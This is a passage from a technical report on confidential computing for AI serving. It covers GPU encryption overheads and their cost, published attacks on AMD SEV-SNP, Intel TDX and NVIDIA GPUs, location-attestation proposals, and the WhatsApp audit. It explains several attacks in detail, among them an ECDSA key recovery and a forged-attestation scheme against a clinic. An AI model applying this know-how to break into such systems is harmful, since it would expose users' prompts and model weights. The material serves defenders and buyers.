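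Software explains most of the variation in these losses. On a single B200, patches reduced the loss from over 30 percent to under 1 percent, although Asad and Grunseid used different models for the two measurements. Verma and Drean saw losses of around 1 percent with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference server, which NVIDIA had already adapted for confidential computing. Yin and Wang reduced the loss on one model to about 1 percent by changing a single scheduling setting, relative to a normal server with the same setting.

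Faster hardware increases the relative penalty because a fixed delay takes up more of a shorter step. For the same workload, Yin and Wang measured a penalty of about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300.

The loss also depends on the workload. When Yin and Wang limited the rate of incoming requests, the B300 lost only 1.1 percent, since a server with spare capacity can absorb the delay. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. A service that classifies documents with one-word answers should therefore lose more than one that writes reports.

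Small differences between these studies mean little. Asad and Grunseid estimate that their single runs vary by about two percentage points, and Yin and Wang draw conclusions only from large effects. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the 14 settings in its table reach that level. NVIDIA also ran its baseline without an SGLang memory option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a fully tuned normal server might have been faster.

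### Repairs and how much they recover

Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without CUDA graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode penalty. CUDA graphs are usually on by default, but some debugging and interpretability tools turn them off.

The next fix is to turn off vLLM's default asynchronous scheduling, which prepares the next step while the previous step's output is still on its way back. In confidential mode the transfers cannot overlap, so on a B300 this scheduling slows the server down. The `--no-async-scheduling` option raised throughput in Yin and Wang's tests from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 for a normal server with default settings. That recovered 57 percent of the loss and left a gap of 9 percent. On an H200 the option made almost no difference.

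A better fix keeps the overlap and moves the blocking readback to a separate worker thread, so that the main thread can prepare the next step. In patched SGLang, this cut the time per token on one B200 from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode. Yin and Wang's version for vLLM reached 5,518 tokens per second with 512 requests in progress, compared with 5,026 before the fix and 6,020 in normal mode. By these figures, it closed about half the gap and reached 92 percent of normal throughput, although they write in their abstract that it closed up to 92 percent of the gap. They had no chance to repeat the B300 test.

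Some ordinary optimisations need to be tested again:

- Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which adds crossings. It raised Verma and Drean's single-GPU penalty from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent.
- Pinned memory, which normally speeds up copies, moved 4 to 11 gigabytes per second in their tests, while ordinary memory moved 15.
- Inference software often times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode restricts the usual GPU timers to prevent side channels, so the software may choose badly unless a patch gives it another clock.
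- Servers sometimes move a conversation's stored intermediate results, the KV cache, to the processor's memory and back. Restoring them raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds on a B300. Synchronous scheduling brought it down to 413.

Model loading times can improve even more. With vLLM's default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gibibyte model, onto a confidential B300. It took this long because the loader read, prepared and copied the weights one piece after another. The transfer alone should take about six seconds at the bandwidth limit of 11 gigabytes per second. An existing faster loader took 36 seconds. Spreading the copies over eight contexts reduced this to 20 seconds, and creating those contexts in advance reduced it to 8.4 seconds. Much of the improvement therefore came from better loading in general, and the comparison does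 not show how much slower confidential mode is than normal mode.

### Several GPUs, and training

Splitting a model across GPUs adds a slowdown that these repairs do not remove. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted NVLink connections carried 11 to 18 percent less data per second, and that a small write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean measured almost the same write delay on Hopper, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so encryption may not be the cause. They suspect the GPU's firmware. Because the switches between GPUs cannot read encrypted traffic, Blackwell's confidential mode also disables multicast, a feature that lets the switches add up results for the GPUs.

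Operators can limit this loss by splitting the model across no more GPUs than necessary. Asad and Grunseid's MoE model lost about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four, and four GPUs delivered 94 percent of the throughput of eight. For that model, using four GPUs instead of eight would save far more money than eliminating the confidential-computing penalty.

Training depends more on communication, since the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. Asad and Grunseid report that protection slowed training by 10 to 13 percent on eight B200s. A step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 for a 41-billion-parameter model, and 2.40 instead of 2.16 for a mixture-of-experts model. Switching the first model to FP8, a more compact number format, raised the slowdown to 24 percent. Verma and Drean report that throughput fell 18 to 21 percent when they retrained all of a model's weights,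 and 30 to 32 percent when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports much larger slowdowns. In its tests, training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.64 times in the worst case, when every exchange between GPUs was encrypted and authenticated. Combining small exchanges into larger ones reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. The results suggest that frequent small messages can greatly slow protected training, but they are a poor guide to how Blackwell GPUs linked by NVLink will perform.

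### H100s and ordinary processors

Many confidential machines still use the H100, and measurements of its overhead also vary. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) put it below 5 percent for most typical queries. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reported 4 to 8 percent with a small Llama 2 model. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) reported up to 6.7 percent, including the overhead of its own system for separating users' data.

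*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on Google Cloud. The wait for the first token rose by 22 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 28 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, calculated as a share of confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the measure used in the table above, the losses are 15 and 17 percent. With the larger model, the confidential server peaked at 0.84 requests per second, compared with 1.01 in normal mode.

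Loading models causes most of the slowdown when one GPU takes turns running several of them. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput in this setup was 45 to 70 percent higher in normal mode, so confidential mode lost 31 to 41 percent. With a 40-second deadline, the confidential server completed about 50 percent of requests in time, and the normal one about 70 percent. A provider that offers many rarely used models may do better to keep each one loaded on its own GPU.

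Small models can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on a single Intel server processor and lost 5 to 11 percent of its speed with TDX and 5 to 6 percent with SGX, compared with the same processor without a virtual machine. With two processors, TDX lost 12 to 24 percent, and SGX became impractical. At the Google Cloud spot prices they used in 2025, generating tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on an Intel processor with few simultaneous requests. The two cost the same at 128 simultaneous requests, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. A processor is therefore worth considering for a small model with light use, such as one that sorts a clinic's letters overnight.

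### From a slowdown to a price

The cost per token is the hourly rental price divided by the number of tokens produced in an hour. If confidential mode loses a share *s* of throughput and the provider adds a surcharge *u*, the cost per token is multiplied by

(1 + *u*) / (1 − *s*)

Without a surcharge, a 3 percent loss adds about 3 percent to the cost per token, a 26 percent loss adds 35 percent, and a 40 percent loss adds 67 percent. (Wang and colleagues' 17.7 and 21.1 percent are already cost increases of this kind.)

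The example below uses Yin and Wang's throughput on one B300. The rental price of $4 an hour and the 10 percent surcharge are assumed for easy arithmetic and are not market prices. Costs are proportional to the rental price, so at $8 an hour every cost doubles.

| Setting | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | With 10% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, default scheduling | 4,522 | $0.246 | Does not apply |
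| Confidential, default scheduling | 3,550 | $0.313 | $0.344 |
| Confidential, synchronous scheduling | 4,104 | $0.271 | $0.298 |

Changing one setting saves more here than the surcharge costs. These figures assume a GPU that is always busy. If it is idle half the day, the slowdown adds nothing to the bill until traffic at the busiest hour requires another GPU. But a customer who needs two Hopper GPUs and has to rent all eight to protect the links between them pays four times as much, regardless of the benchmark results. Slow loading costs little in rent, about 32 cents for 287 seconds at $4 an hour, but customers have to wait while a replacement server starts.

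### Testing before committing

A buyer can estimate the penalty for their own service with a paired test:

1. Use the service's own mix of prompt lengths, answer lengths and arrival times. Test short and long answers separately.
2. Run both modes on the same machine with the same driver, model files and number of GPUs. On a rented cloud, where the customer may be unable to switch modes, compare matching confidential and ordinary machine types, as Chrapek and colleagues did on Azure.
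3. Tune each mode separately and compare the best results. A normal server with its useful features turned off makes the penalty look too small.
4. Test the configuration that will go into service and confirm that it passes attestation. Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot disabled, and Yang and colleagues used the GPU's developer mode.
5. Restart the machine between runs, alternate the modes, and run each at least five times. Report the median and the spread.
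6. Increase the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stops rising. At each level, record tokens per second, the wait for the first token and the time per token, including the slowest 1 percent of requests.
7. Time a complete start, including attestation, key release and loading the weights. Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks leave out attestation and the VM's start-up.

Several measurements can mislead. Asad and Grunseid saw a GPU that earlier programs had left in a bad state show 100 percent utilisation while working slowly, and a penalty of 2 percent appeared to be 16 percent. Lower power use usually means that the GPU is waiting, not that it is more efficient. CUDA's event timers can return negative durations in confidential mode, so measuring total elapsed time is safer. First-token delays are hard to compare when only one of the servers is full. With 32 requests in progress,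 Wang and colleagues measured delays of 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. At 40 and 50 requests, when both servers were near their limits, the difference was under 10 percent.

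## Attacks on the hardware itself

Researchers have broken both SEV-SNP and TDX, the two confidential VM designs on sale, in several cases with equipment that cost less than a laptop. Some attacks need only control of the host's software, so an intruder could carry them out remotely. Others require someone to open the server and fit a device. Manufacturers usually fix flaws that host software can exploit, because they promise to keep out a hostile host, but they usually decline responsibility for attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

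### Following a guest one instruction at a time

The host decides when a confidential VM runs and can interrupt it with a timer. If the timer is short enough, the VM executes a single instruction between interruptions. The host can't read the VM's registers, but it can count instructions and see which memory pages the VM uses. If the number of instructions depends on a secret, the count can reveal it.

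Intel built a countermeasure against single-stepping into the TDX module. If the time between two interruptions is too short, the module lets the guest run a random number of further instructions before the host regains control. In 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck defeated this with TDXdown. They slowed the processor's clock so that a single instruction took long enough to pass the timing check. They also found that the countermeasure itself leaked how many instructions the guest had executed. Intel tightened the timing check in an update to the module. In 2025, researchers from Graz and Lübeck published TDXploit, which uses other techniques to single-step TDX guests and also observes the processor's caches. A buyer should require a current TDX module, but assume that a skilled host may still be able to follow a guest's execution closely.

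AMD guests have the same problem. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes SEV-Step, a tool that uses a timer to single-step them. It also cites attacks that extracted cryptographic keys from performance counters and power readings. AMD's recent chips can hide a guest's performance counters from the host.

These attacks work best on short secrets that a program handles predictably, such as encryption keys. Cryptographic libraries use constant-time code to defend against them, performing the same steps whatever the secret is. Ordinary text-processing code is rarely constant-time, so the program that splits a prompt into tokens may leak something about the text.

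### False interrupts and other hostile input

An interrupt makes the processor pause a program and run a handler in the operating system. The host can legitimately send interrupts to a guest, for instance when a network packet arrives. Heckler and WeSee, both from 2024, attack the guest with unexpected interrupts.

Heckler sends the interrupt that old 32-bit programs use to call the Linux kernel. The interrupt's handler changes a register of whatever program was running. If the interrupt arrives while a login program is checking a password, the change can make the program accept a wrong password. The attack worked on both TDX and SEV-SNP.

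WeSee falsely triggers the exception that an SEV-SNP guest uses to request services from the host. The guest's exception handler can then copy private data out to the host or write the host's values into private memory.

Linux developers changed the handlers in the guest kernel to stop both attacks. The customer therefore has to install the fix, and a guest with an old kernel is still exposed even on a new processor.

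A related attack from 2025 uses the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the guest. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs. Shen and Qin report that the launch measurement does not cover the tables, so a guest with a correct measurement can still run the host's code. They recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate parts of the guest from each other.

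### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a secret

A value written twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext both times, so an attacker who can watch the encrypted memory can sometimes recover a private key.

ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures, shows how. For every signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*h* + *r* · *d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

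Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can solve for the private key:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

The program computes *r* by working through *k* a few bits at a time. Each group selects an entry from a table, and the program copies that entry to a working location in memory. Suppose the groups are two bits long, so the table has entries 0 to 3. Suppose also that the attacker has already built a dictionary of the four ciphertexts that can appear at the working location. The ciphertexts below are invented.

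| Step | Ciphertext at the working location | Matching entry | Bits of *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C4 7B … | 1 | 01 |
| 2 | 0E 52 … | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 91 D0 … | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | C4 7B … | 1 | 01 |

The attacker reads off 01111001 without decrypting anything. A real *k* typically has 256 bits, but the method is the same. Constant-time code does not prevent this attack, because the program still writes a value that depends on the secret.

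On older AMD processors, the hypervisor can read a guest's ciphertext directly, so this attack needs no special equipment. Heracles (2025) extended it to data that the guest rarely rewrites. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor move a guest's pages, and the processor re-encrypts each page for its new address. The hypervisor can therefore place a known value and a secret one at the same address at different times. If the two ciphertexts match, the values are equal, so the hypervisor can test guesses about the secret.

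AMD counters Heracles with ciphertext hiding, a feature of fifth-generation EPYC chips that stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. A guest can also refuse to let the host move its pages. A guest whose launch policy requires neither protection is still exposed to the attack. TDX already hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor, so an attacker has to physically tap the memory bus to read it.

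### Sabotaging SEV-SNP as it starts

SEV-SNP records page ownership in the Reverse Map Table, which the Secure Processor fills in when the machine starts. Several attacks interfere during this setup, before the protection is complete.

RMPocalypse (2025) exploited a gap in the coordination between the main cores and the Secure Processor to control the table's initial contents. Fabricked used the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware, to misroute the Secure Processor's writes so that they never reached the table. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as hostile, so SEV-SNP should withstand both attacks. With Fabricked, a host could forge attestation reports and switch a running guest into debug mode, which lets the host read the guest's memory. The researchers disclosed Fabricked in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with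 'Fabricked'*).

AMD had already released fixes in November and December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version that a patched machine reports in its attestation: 0x1D on EPYC 7003, 0x1C on EPYC 8004 and 9004, and 0x5 on EPYC 9005. A client can require at least these versions.

A similar attack, Mior, followed in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team at ETH Zurich redirected the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a graphics card the team controlled. The card returned the values that the Secure Processor expected, so the machine started without errors while part of the real table stayed empty. The team then turned on debugging for a protected guest and read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. It also copied a harmless VM's measurement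 into a malicious VM. Ciphertext hiding was on but did not prevent the attack.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), a summary by the team behind the attack, classes Mior as a software-only attack. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable PCIe device, which AI servers contain by design. The team demonstrated the attack on one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135, and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected.

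Skyfall, made public the same week, reads data left in the processor's cache. The hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, but by then the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved registers, and it doesn't clear them. The hypervisor can then recover them through a timing flaw that AMD disclosed in 2025. The researchers obtained a disk encryption key this way, but they had altered the test VM to pause while the key was in its registers. A real attacker would have to single-step the guest to that point. According to the researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, the flaw also exposes AMD's decrypted processor microcode.

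Other flaws let the host damage a guest's data without reading it. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a setting that makes the Secure Processor copy outdated memory, so the guest's latest changes disappear. The flaw affects fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC chips. StackWarp corrupts the pointer a guest uses to track its function calls, which can divert the program. In July 2025, AMD began issuing microcode to fix it, according to the company's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

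### The secret behind attestation keys on AMD's Milan chips

All these repairs depend on customers being able to tell a repaired machine from an unrepaired one, which they can no longer do on AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, code-named Milan.

Each chip contains a 256-bit root secret, stored in microscopic fuses. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret through a chain of hashes:

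seed 255 = root secret
seed (*i* − 1) = hash(seed *i*)

Firmware with security version 10 receives a key derived from seed 10. It can compute seed 9 by hashing seed 10, but it can't run the hash backwards to get seed 11. If attackers break version 10, they can sign reports as version 10 or older, but a customer who requires version 11 will reject those reports. The root secret is at the top of the chain, so anyone who has it can compute the key for every version.

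Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from an EPYC 7413 using only software. They first installed an outdated firmware release through the server's remote-management controller. A flaw in the chip's permanent boot code then let them run their own program on the Secure Processor, a step they call MilanLaunchy. In the second step, BadFuse, they found that AMD had blocked programs from reading the fuses but not from changing them. They worked out the secret by changing fuses and observing how the derived keys changed.

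An attacker with the secret can forge an attestation report that lists the latest firmware and any measurement, and sign it with the matching key. The signature is valid under AMD's certificates even if the machine runs firmware from 2021 or has no protection switched on.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy. This reply doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator, though it makes sense for a company that protects its own servers and can keep their firmware current. A malicious operator can reinstall the old firmware, and the permanent boot code will accept it. The customer could previously detect this from the version number in the attestation report, but the attacker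 can now forge that number.

AMD cannot change the boot code in chips it has already sold, so a customer who wants protection from the operator should refuse Milan machines. The client can do this automatically, since AMD uses a different signing key for each processor family. Shen and Qin propose hardware changes, such as write protection for the fuses, that could help future chips. Other researchers had already extracted these secrets from Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips, but only by disturbing the chip's power supply, which requires physical access.

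| Software attack | Repair | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| TDXdown, TDXploit | TDX module update for TDXdown; ask the provider about TDXploit | TDX machines with an old module |
| Heckler | Guest kernel update | TDX and SEV-SNP guests with old kernels |
| WeSee | Guest kernel update | SEV-SNP guests with old kernels |
| Heracles | Ciphertext hiding, or a policy against moving pages | AMD guests that require neither |
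| Fabricked | AMD firmware, November–December 2025 | EPYC 7003 to 9005 with older firmware |
| Mior | AMD firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | Zen 5 without the repair, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| Skyfall | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | AMD servers without the repair |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | None that a remote customer can verify | EPYC 7003 (Milan) |

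Server makers have to pass AMD's platform firmware on to data centres, so a fix dated August may reach a rented machine months later.

### Attacks through the memory slots

Memory modules plug into slots on the server's main board, and everything the processor writes to them crosses exposed contacts. Physical attacks on confidential VMs have mostly targeted these contacts because they are easy to reach.

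BadRAM (2024) alters a small chip on the memory module that records its capacity, changing the value to twice the real size. It needs no device between module and slot. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cells, and an attacker can use the second to bypass the Reverse Map Table. AMD added a start-up check for such duplicates and includes the result in the attestation report. In some cases software alone can alter the chip, which may be why AMD fixed this vulnerability.

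Battering RAM uses a cheap interposer on DDR4 memory that behaves normally during the start-up check and creates the duplicate addresses later. It worked against SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. WireTap, a passive attack from 2025, recorded ciphertexts on DDR4 memory and used their repetition to recover an SGX attestation key.

*TEE.fail* extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000, which made the attack seem practical only for governments. Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 machines, which had the newest protections.

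The most damaging attack was on Intel's attestation. Every Intel machine with SGX or TDX runs a small enclave, in ordinary encrypted memory, that holds a long-term key for certifying the machine's other attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key by watching a single signing operation. The machine had Intel's best rating, "UpToDate", which meant all of Intel's fixes were installed. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection.

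AMD's attestation keys stay inside the Secure Processor, where an interposer can't read them. On the AMD machine, the researchers instead recovered a signing key from a program running in a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding was available on that chip, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, not an interposer on the memory bus.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked the blockchain platform Secret Network, where all validators share one master key. Breaking into one enclave gave them the key that protected the whole network. An AI company that decrypts its weights with the same key on hundreds of servers takes a similar risk, because an attacker can choose the least guarded server.

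*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that interferes with memory without reading it. An interposer with parts costing $159 drops selected writes, so the processor later reads the old contents. These decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date.

On TDX, the attacker drops the writes that should clear a new page of the protected page tables. The page keeps old data chosen by the attacker, which then serves as address translations and gives the attacker's own VM access to any physical address. In TDX's basic mode, the attacker can then corrupt another guest's settings, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on debug mode. Once debug mode is on, the host reads the guest's memory and restores the settings, and the guest's attestation never changes. TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents this interference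 with other guests, but the attacker can still give a malicious VM the launch measurement of a trusted one.

TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to suit its old equipment, and an observer might notice the slowdown. DDRop works with the memory running at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software.

| Physical attack | Memory | Designs affected | Repair for existing machines |
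|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | SEV-SNP | Start-up check, visible in attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SEV-SNP, server SGX | None in firmware |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Server SGX | None in firmware |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP | None; Intel says microcode cannot change the encryption |
| DDRop | DDR5 | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP | Cryptographic integrity stops part of the attack on TDX |

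### How a stolen processor key defeats the GPU check

TEE.fail did not break into an NVIDIA GPU. It broke the processor's attestation, on which the GPU's evidence depends. A dishonest operator with a stolen Intel key could deceive a clinic that follows the whole verification procedure:

1. The clinic sends a fresh nonce to what it believes is a confidential VM with a protected GPU. The operator is running the service on an ordinary machine.
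2. The operator generates an encryption key and writes a false TDX report, which contains the approved measurement, the nonce and a hash of that key. The stolen key makes the signature valid.
3. The operator sends the nonce to a genuine GPU in confidential mode on some other computer and receives a genuine report.
4. The clinic checks both reports. The signatures, versions, measurements and nonces are all correct, so it encrypts its prompt with the operator's key.
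5. The operator decrypts the prompt and runs the model on an unprotected GPU.

The clinic relies on the measured software in the confidential VM to report which GPU is doing the work, but here there is no confidential VM. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the substitution with two applications built on Dstack, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE.

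The same attack would defeat key release, because even a broker that checks both reports would send the key for a model's weights to the false machine.

### Attacks aimed at the GPU

Attacks on GPUs themselves have so far revealed less. Two recent attacks exploit Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU among several customers. In both, the attacker is another customer on the same GPU and doesn't need to control the host.

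In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (not the team that studied NVIDIA's drivers) found that launching a program in one partition of an H100 slows certain memory reads in the others. By timing its own reads, a customer can tell which language model another customer is running and estimate the number of tokens in its prompts and answers. The researchers could not test the attack in confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supports that mode with MIG partitioning.

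*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) describes a similar leak in the GH200, a module that joins an NVIDIA processor and GPU. The hardware moves frequently used data from the processor's memory to the GPU's, and partitions share the counters that trigger these moves. The attack estimated the length of the text a neighbour's model was processing to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers answer that their attack doesn't require a shared connection. They tested customers in containers that shared a GPU driver. Customers in separate confidential VMs would each have their own driver, which should close one of the two leaks, but the shared counters might still reveal information.

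Neither attack recovered prompt text or any model weights. Customers who consider prompt length or their choice of model sensitive can avoid both attacks by renting whole GPUs.

Rowhammer attacks instead alter memory by reading the same rows of a memory chip very rapidly, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In May, Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reported on a demonstration in which a program on an RTX 3060 graphics card took full control of the host. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the defence, but in September Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reported that an attack called GPUThor had bypassed it on workstation GPUs. Taking over the host adds little to the threats a confidential VM faces, since its design already assumes the host is hostile. The danger would be greater with direct links, which give a GPU access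 to the VM's private memory.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD consider TEE.fail out of scope, like other attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that let someone with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor. It states that this attack also "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", yet AMD released fixes in December 2025. AMD sometimes fixes flaws that require physical access when a firmware update is enough, but fixing TEE.fail would require a new chip.

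The manufacturers' position is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep out the machine's operator. A cloud company runs the host's software, owns the building and employs the technicians. Apart from the software flaws above, the technology protects customers against an intruder on the host or an administrator working remotely, but not against a cloud company that decides to attack them, because the company can send someone to the rack. Many customers bought the technology to avoid having to trust the cloud company, yet Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud".

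These attacks are difficult in a guarded data centre because an attacker has to get past guards and cameras, open the right server and leave a device in it. TEE.fail and DDRop also need control of the host's software, so a technician without administrator rights would need an accomplice. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a cloud company caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

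This argument is strong against casual theft but weaker in three situations. First, reputation deters only those who expect to be caught, and DDRop leaves the victim's attestation unchanged, so checking it would not reveal the attack. Second, a court or government may compel a company to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access, dishonest staff and tampering during delivery among the ways an interposer could get into a server. Third, some models are valuable enough for a state to bribe a technician.

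A larger weakness is that attestation does not show where a machine is, so the customer may not know whether it is in a guarded data centre. A company that rents a confidential VM from a large cloud provider knows roughly where its data goes, but the company's own users see only a web address and an attestation report, which could come from a server in someone's home.

### Proving where a machine stands

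Several proposals add evidence of location or ownership to the attestation. Rezabek and colleagues' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses the server's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its servers. The confidential VM then presents signed records from the processor and the TPM, and the client checks that both describe the same start-up on the same machine. This check should fail if an operator combines a processor record from a machine outside the data centre with a TPM record from a server inside it.

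The researchers built a prototype for TDX on Google Cloud. It would not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the run-time registers that the comparison needs. Sakurai notes that a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to produce its record and a virtual one takes about 300. Sakurai also notes that TPMs have had security flaws.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and they vote on each new entry. This suits blockchain networks, whose participants don't trust each other, but it is slow and expensive for a company with thousands of servers.

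Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, requires less work. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. The client performs the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one in the organisation's certificates. This extra check takes about 5 milliseconds and works even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. If the organisation sells a server or suspects tampering, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD's alternative signing key for cloud companies identifies the company that requested it.

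None of these schemes prevents an attack by someone who works for the certifying organisation. TEE Anchor explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to that organisation's machines.

| Repair | What the customer learns | Whom the customer must trust, besides the chip's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The VM runs on a server that a cloud company has certified | The cloud company's guards, staff and certificates, and the TPM |
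| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations have confirmed where the chip is | A majority of the members, and the guards at the site |
| TEE Anchor | A named organisation manages the chip | That organisation's guards, staff and suppliers |
| AMD's key for cloud companies | A particular cloud company requested the key | That cloud company |
| New memory encryption | Nothing about location | Nobody else |

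This is a reasonable arrangement for a customer who mainly worries about hackers or remote administrators. The cloud company only has to guard its buildings, and its software stays outside the trusted computing base. The arrangement works poorly when the customer distrusts the party that issues the certificate. For example, if a company sends its model's weights to a hospital group's data centre, a certificate from the hospital group doesn't protect the weights from the group itself. The company would need an independent party to guard the servers, or its own locked cage in the building.

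Changing the memory encryption would remove the need for such certificates as a defense against interposers. Varying the encryption with every write would stop the dictionaries that TEE.fail relies on, and detecting outdated data would stop DDRop. Early SGX did both, but Intel later dropped them to gain speed and capacity. Sakurai judges that, as of 2026, waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic. Until then, programmers can protect the most valuable keys by combining them with fresh random numbers before writing them to memory, but this is impractical for the weights of a whole model.

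## Errors and breaches in deployed systems

In 2026, attackers got into AI services built on confidential hardware at least three times without attacking a chip. They exploited a missing permission check, a server running with its protection bypassed, and an administrative function that required no password. Auditors had found similar errors in WhatsApp's AI service before it launched. Exploiting such mistakes takes much less skill than attacking a memory bus, and a deployer can test for most of them.

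### The WhatsApp audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages between its users' phones, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. Summarising those messages with a large model means sending them to a server, so Meta runs the model in confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Trail of Bits' report on the 12-week review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. In April 2026, Trail of Bits explained the most instructive issues in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

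After the measurement, the service loaded some configuration files that set environment variables, the named settings a program reads as it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library to load into a program before all others. A malicious insider at Meta could have set it to a library of their own, which would then have run inside the TEE and could have sent every message to another server. Users' phones would not have detected this, because the measurement would still have matched the approved program. Meta now accepts only variables made up of harmless characters and rejects known dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD.

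Trail of Bits advises developers either to measure a piece of data or to treat it as hostile. Measuring is safer for data that rarely changes, because a filter for hostile data works only if its author thought of every dangerous setting.

The measurement also left out the tables that the host uses to describe the machine's hardware to the guest. Researchers attacked these same tables in 2025. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device in them, and at startup the VM would have given that device access to protected memory. Meta wrote its own boot loader, which checks signatures on the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

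WhatsApp's app required a minimum firmware version but read the version from the attestation report, where compromised firmware can enter any value. An attacker could have run old firmware with a published flaw, reported a newer version number, and passed the check. The app now reads the version from the AMD-signed certificate for the chip's signing key.

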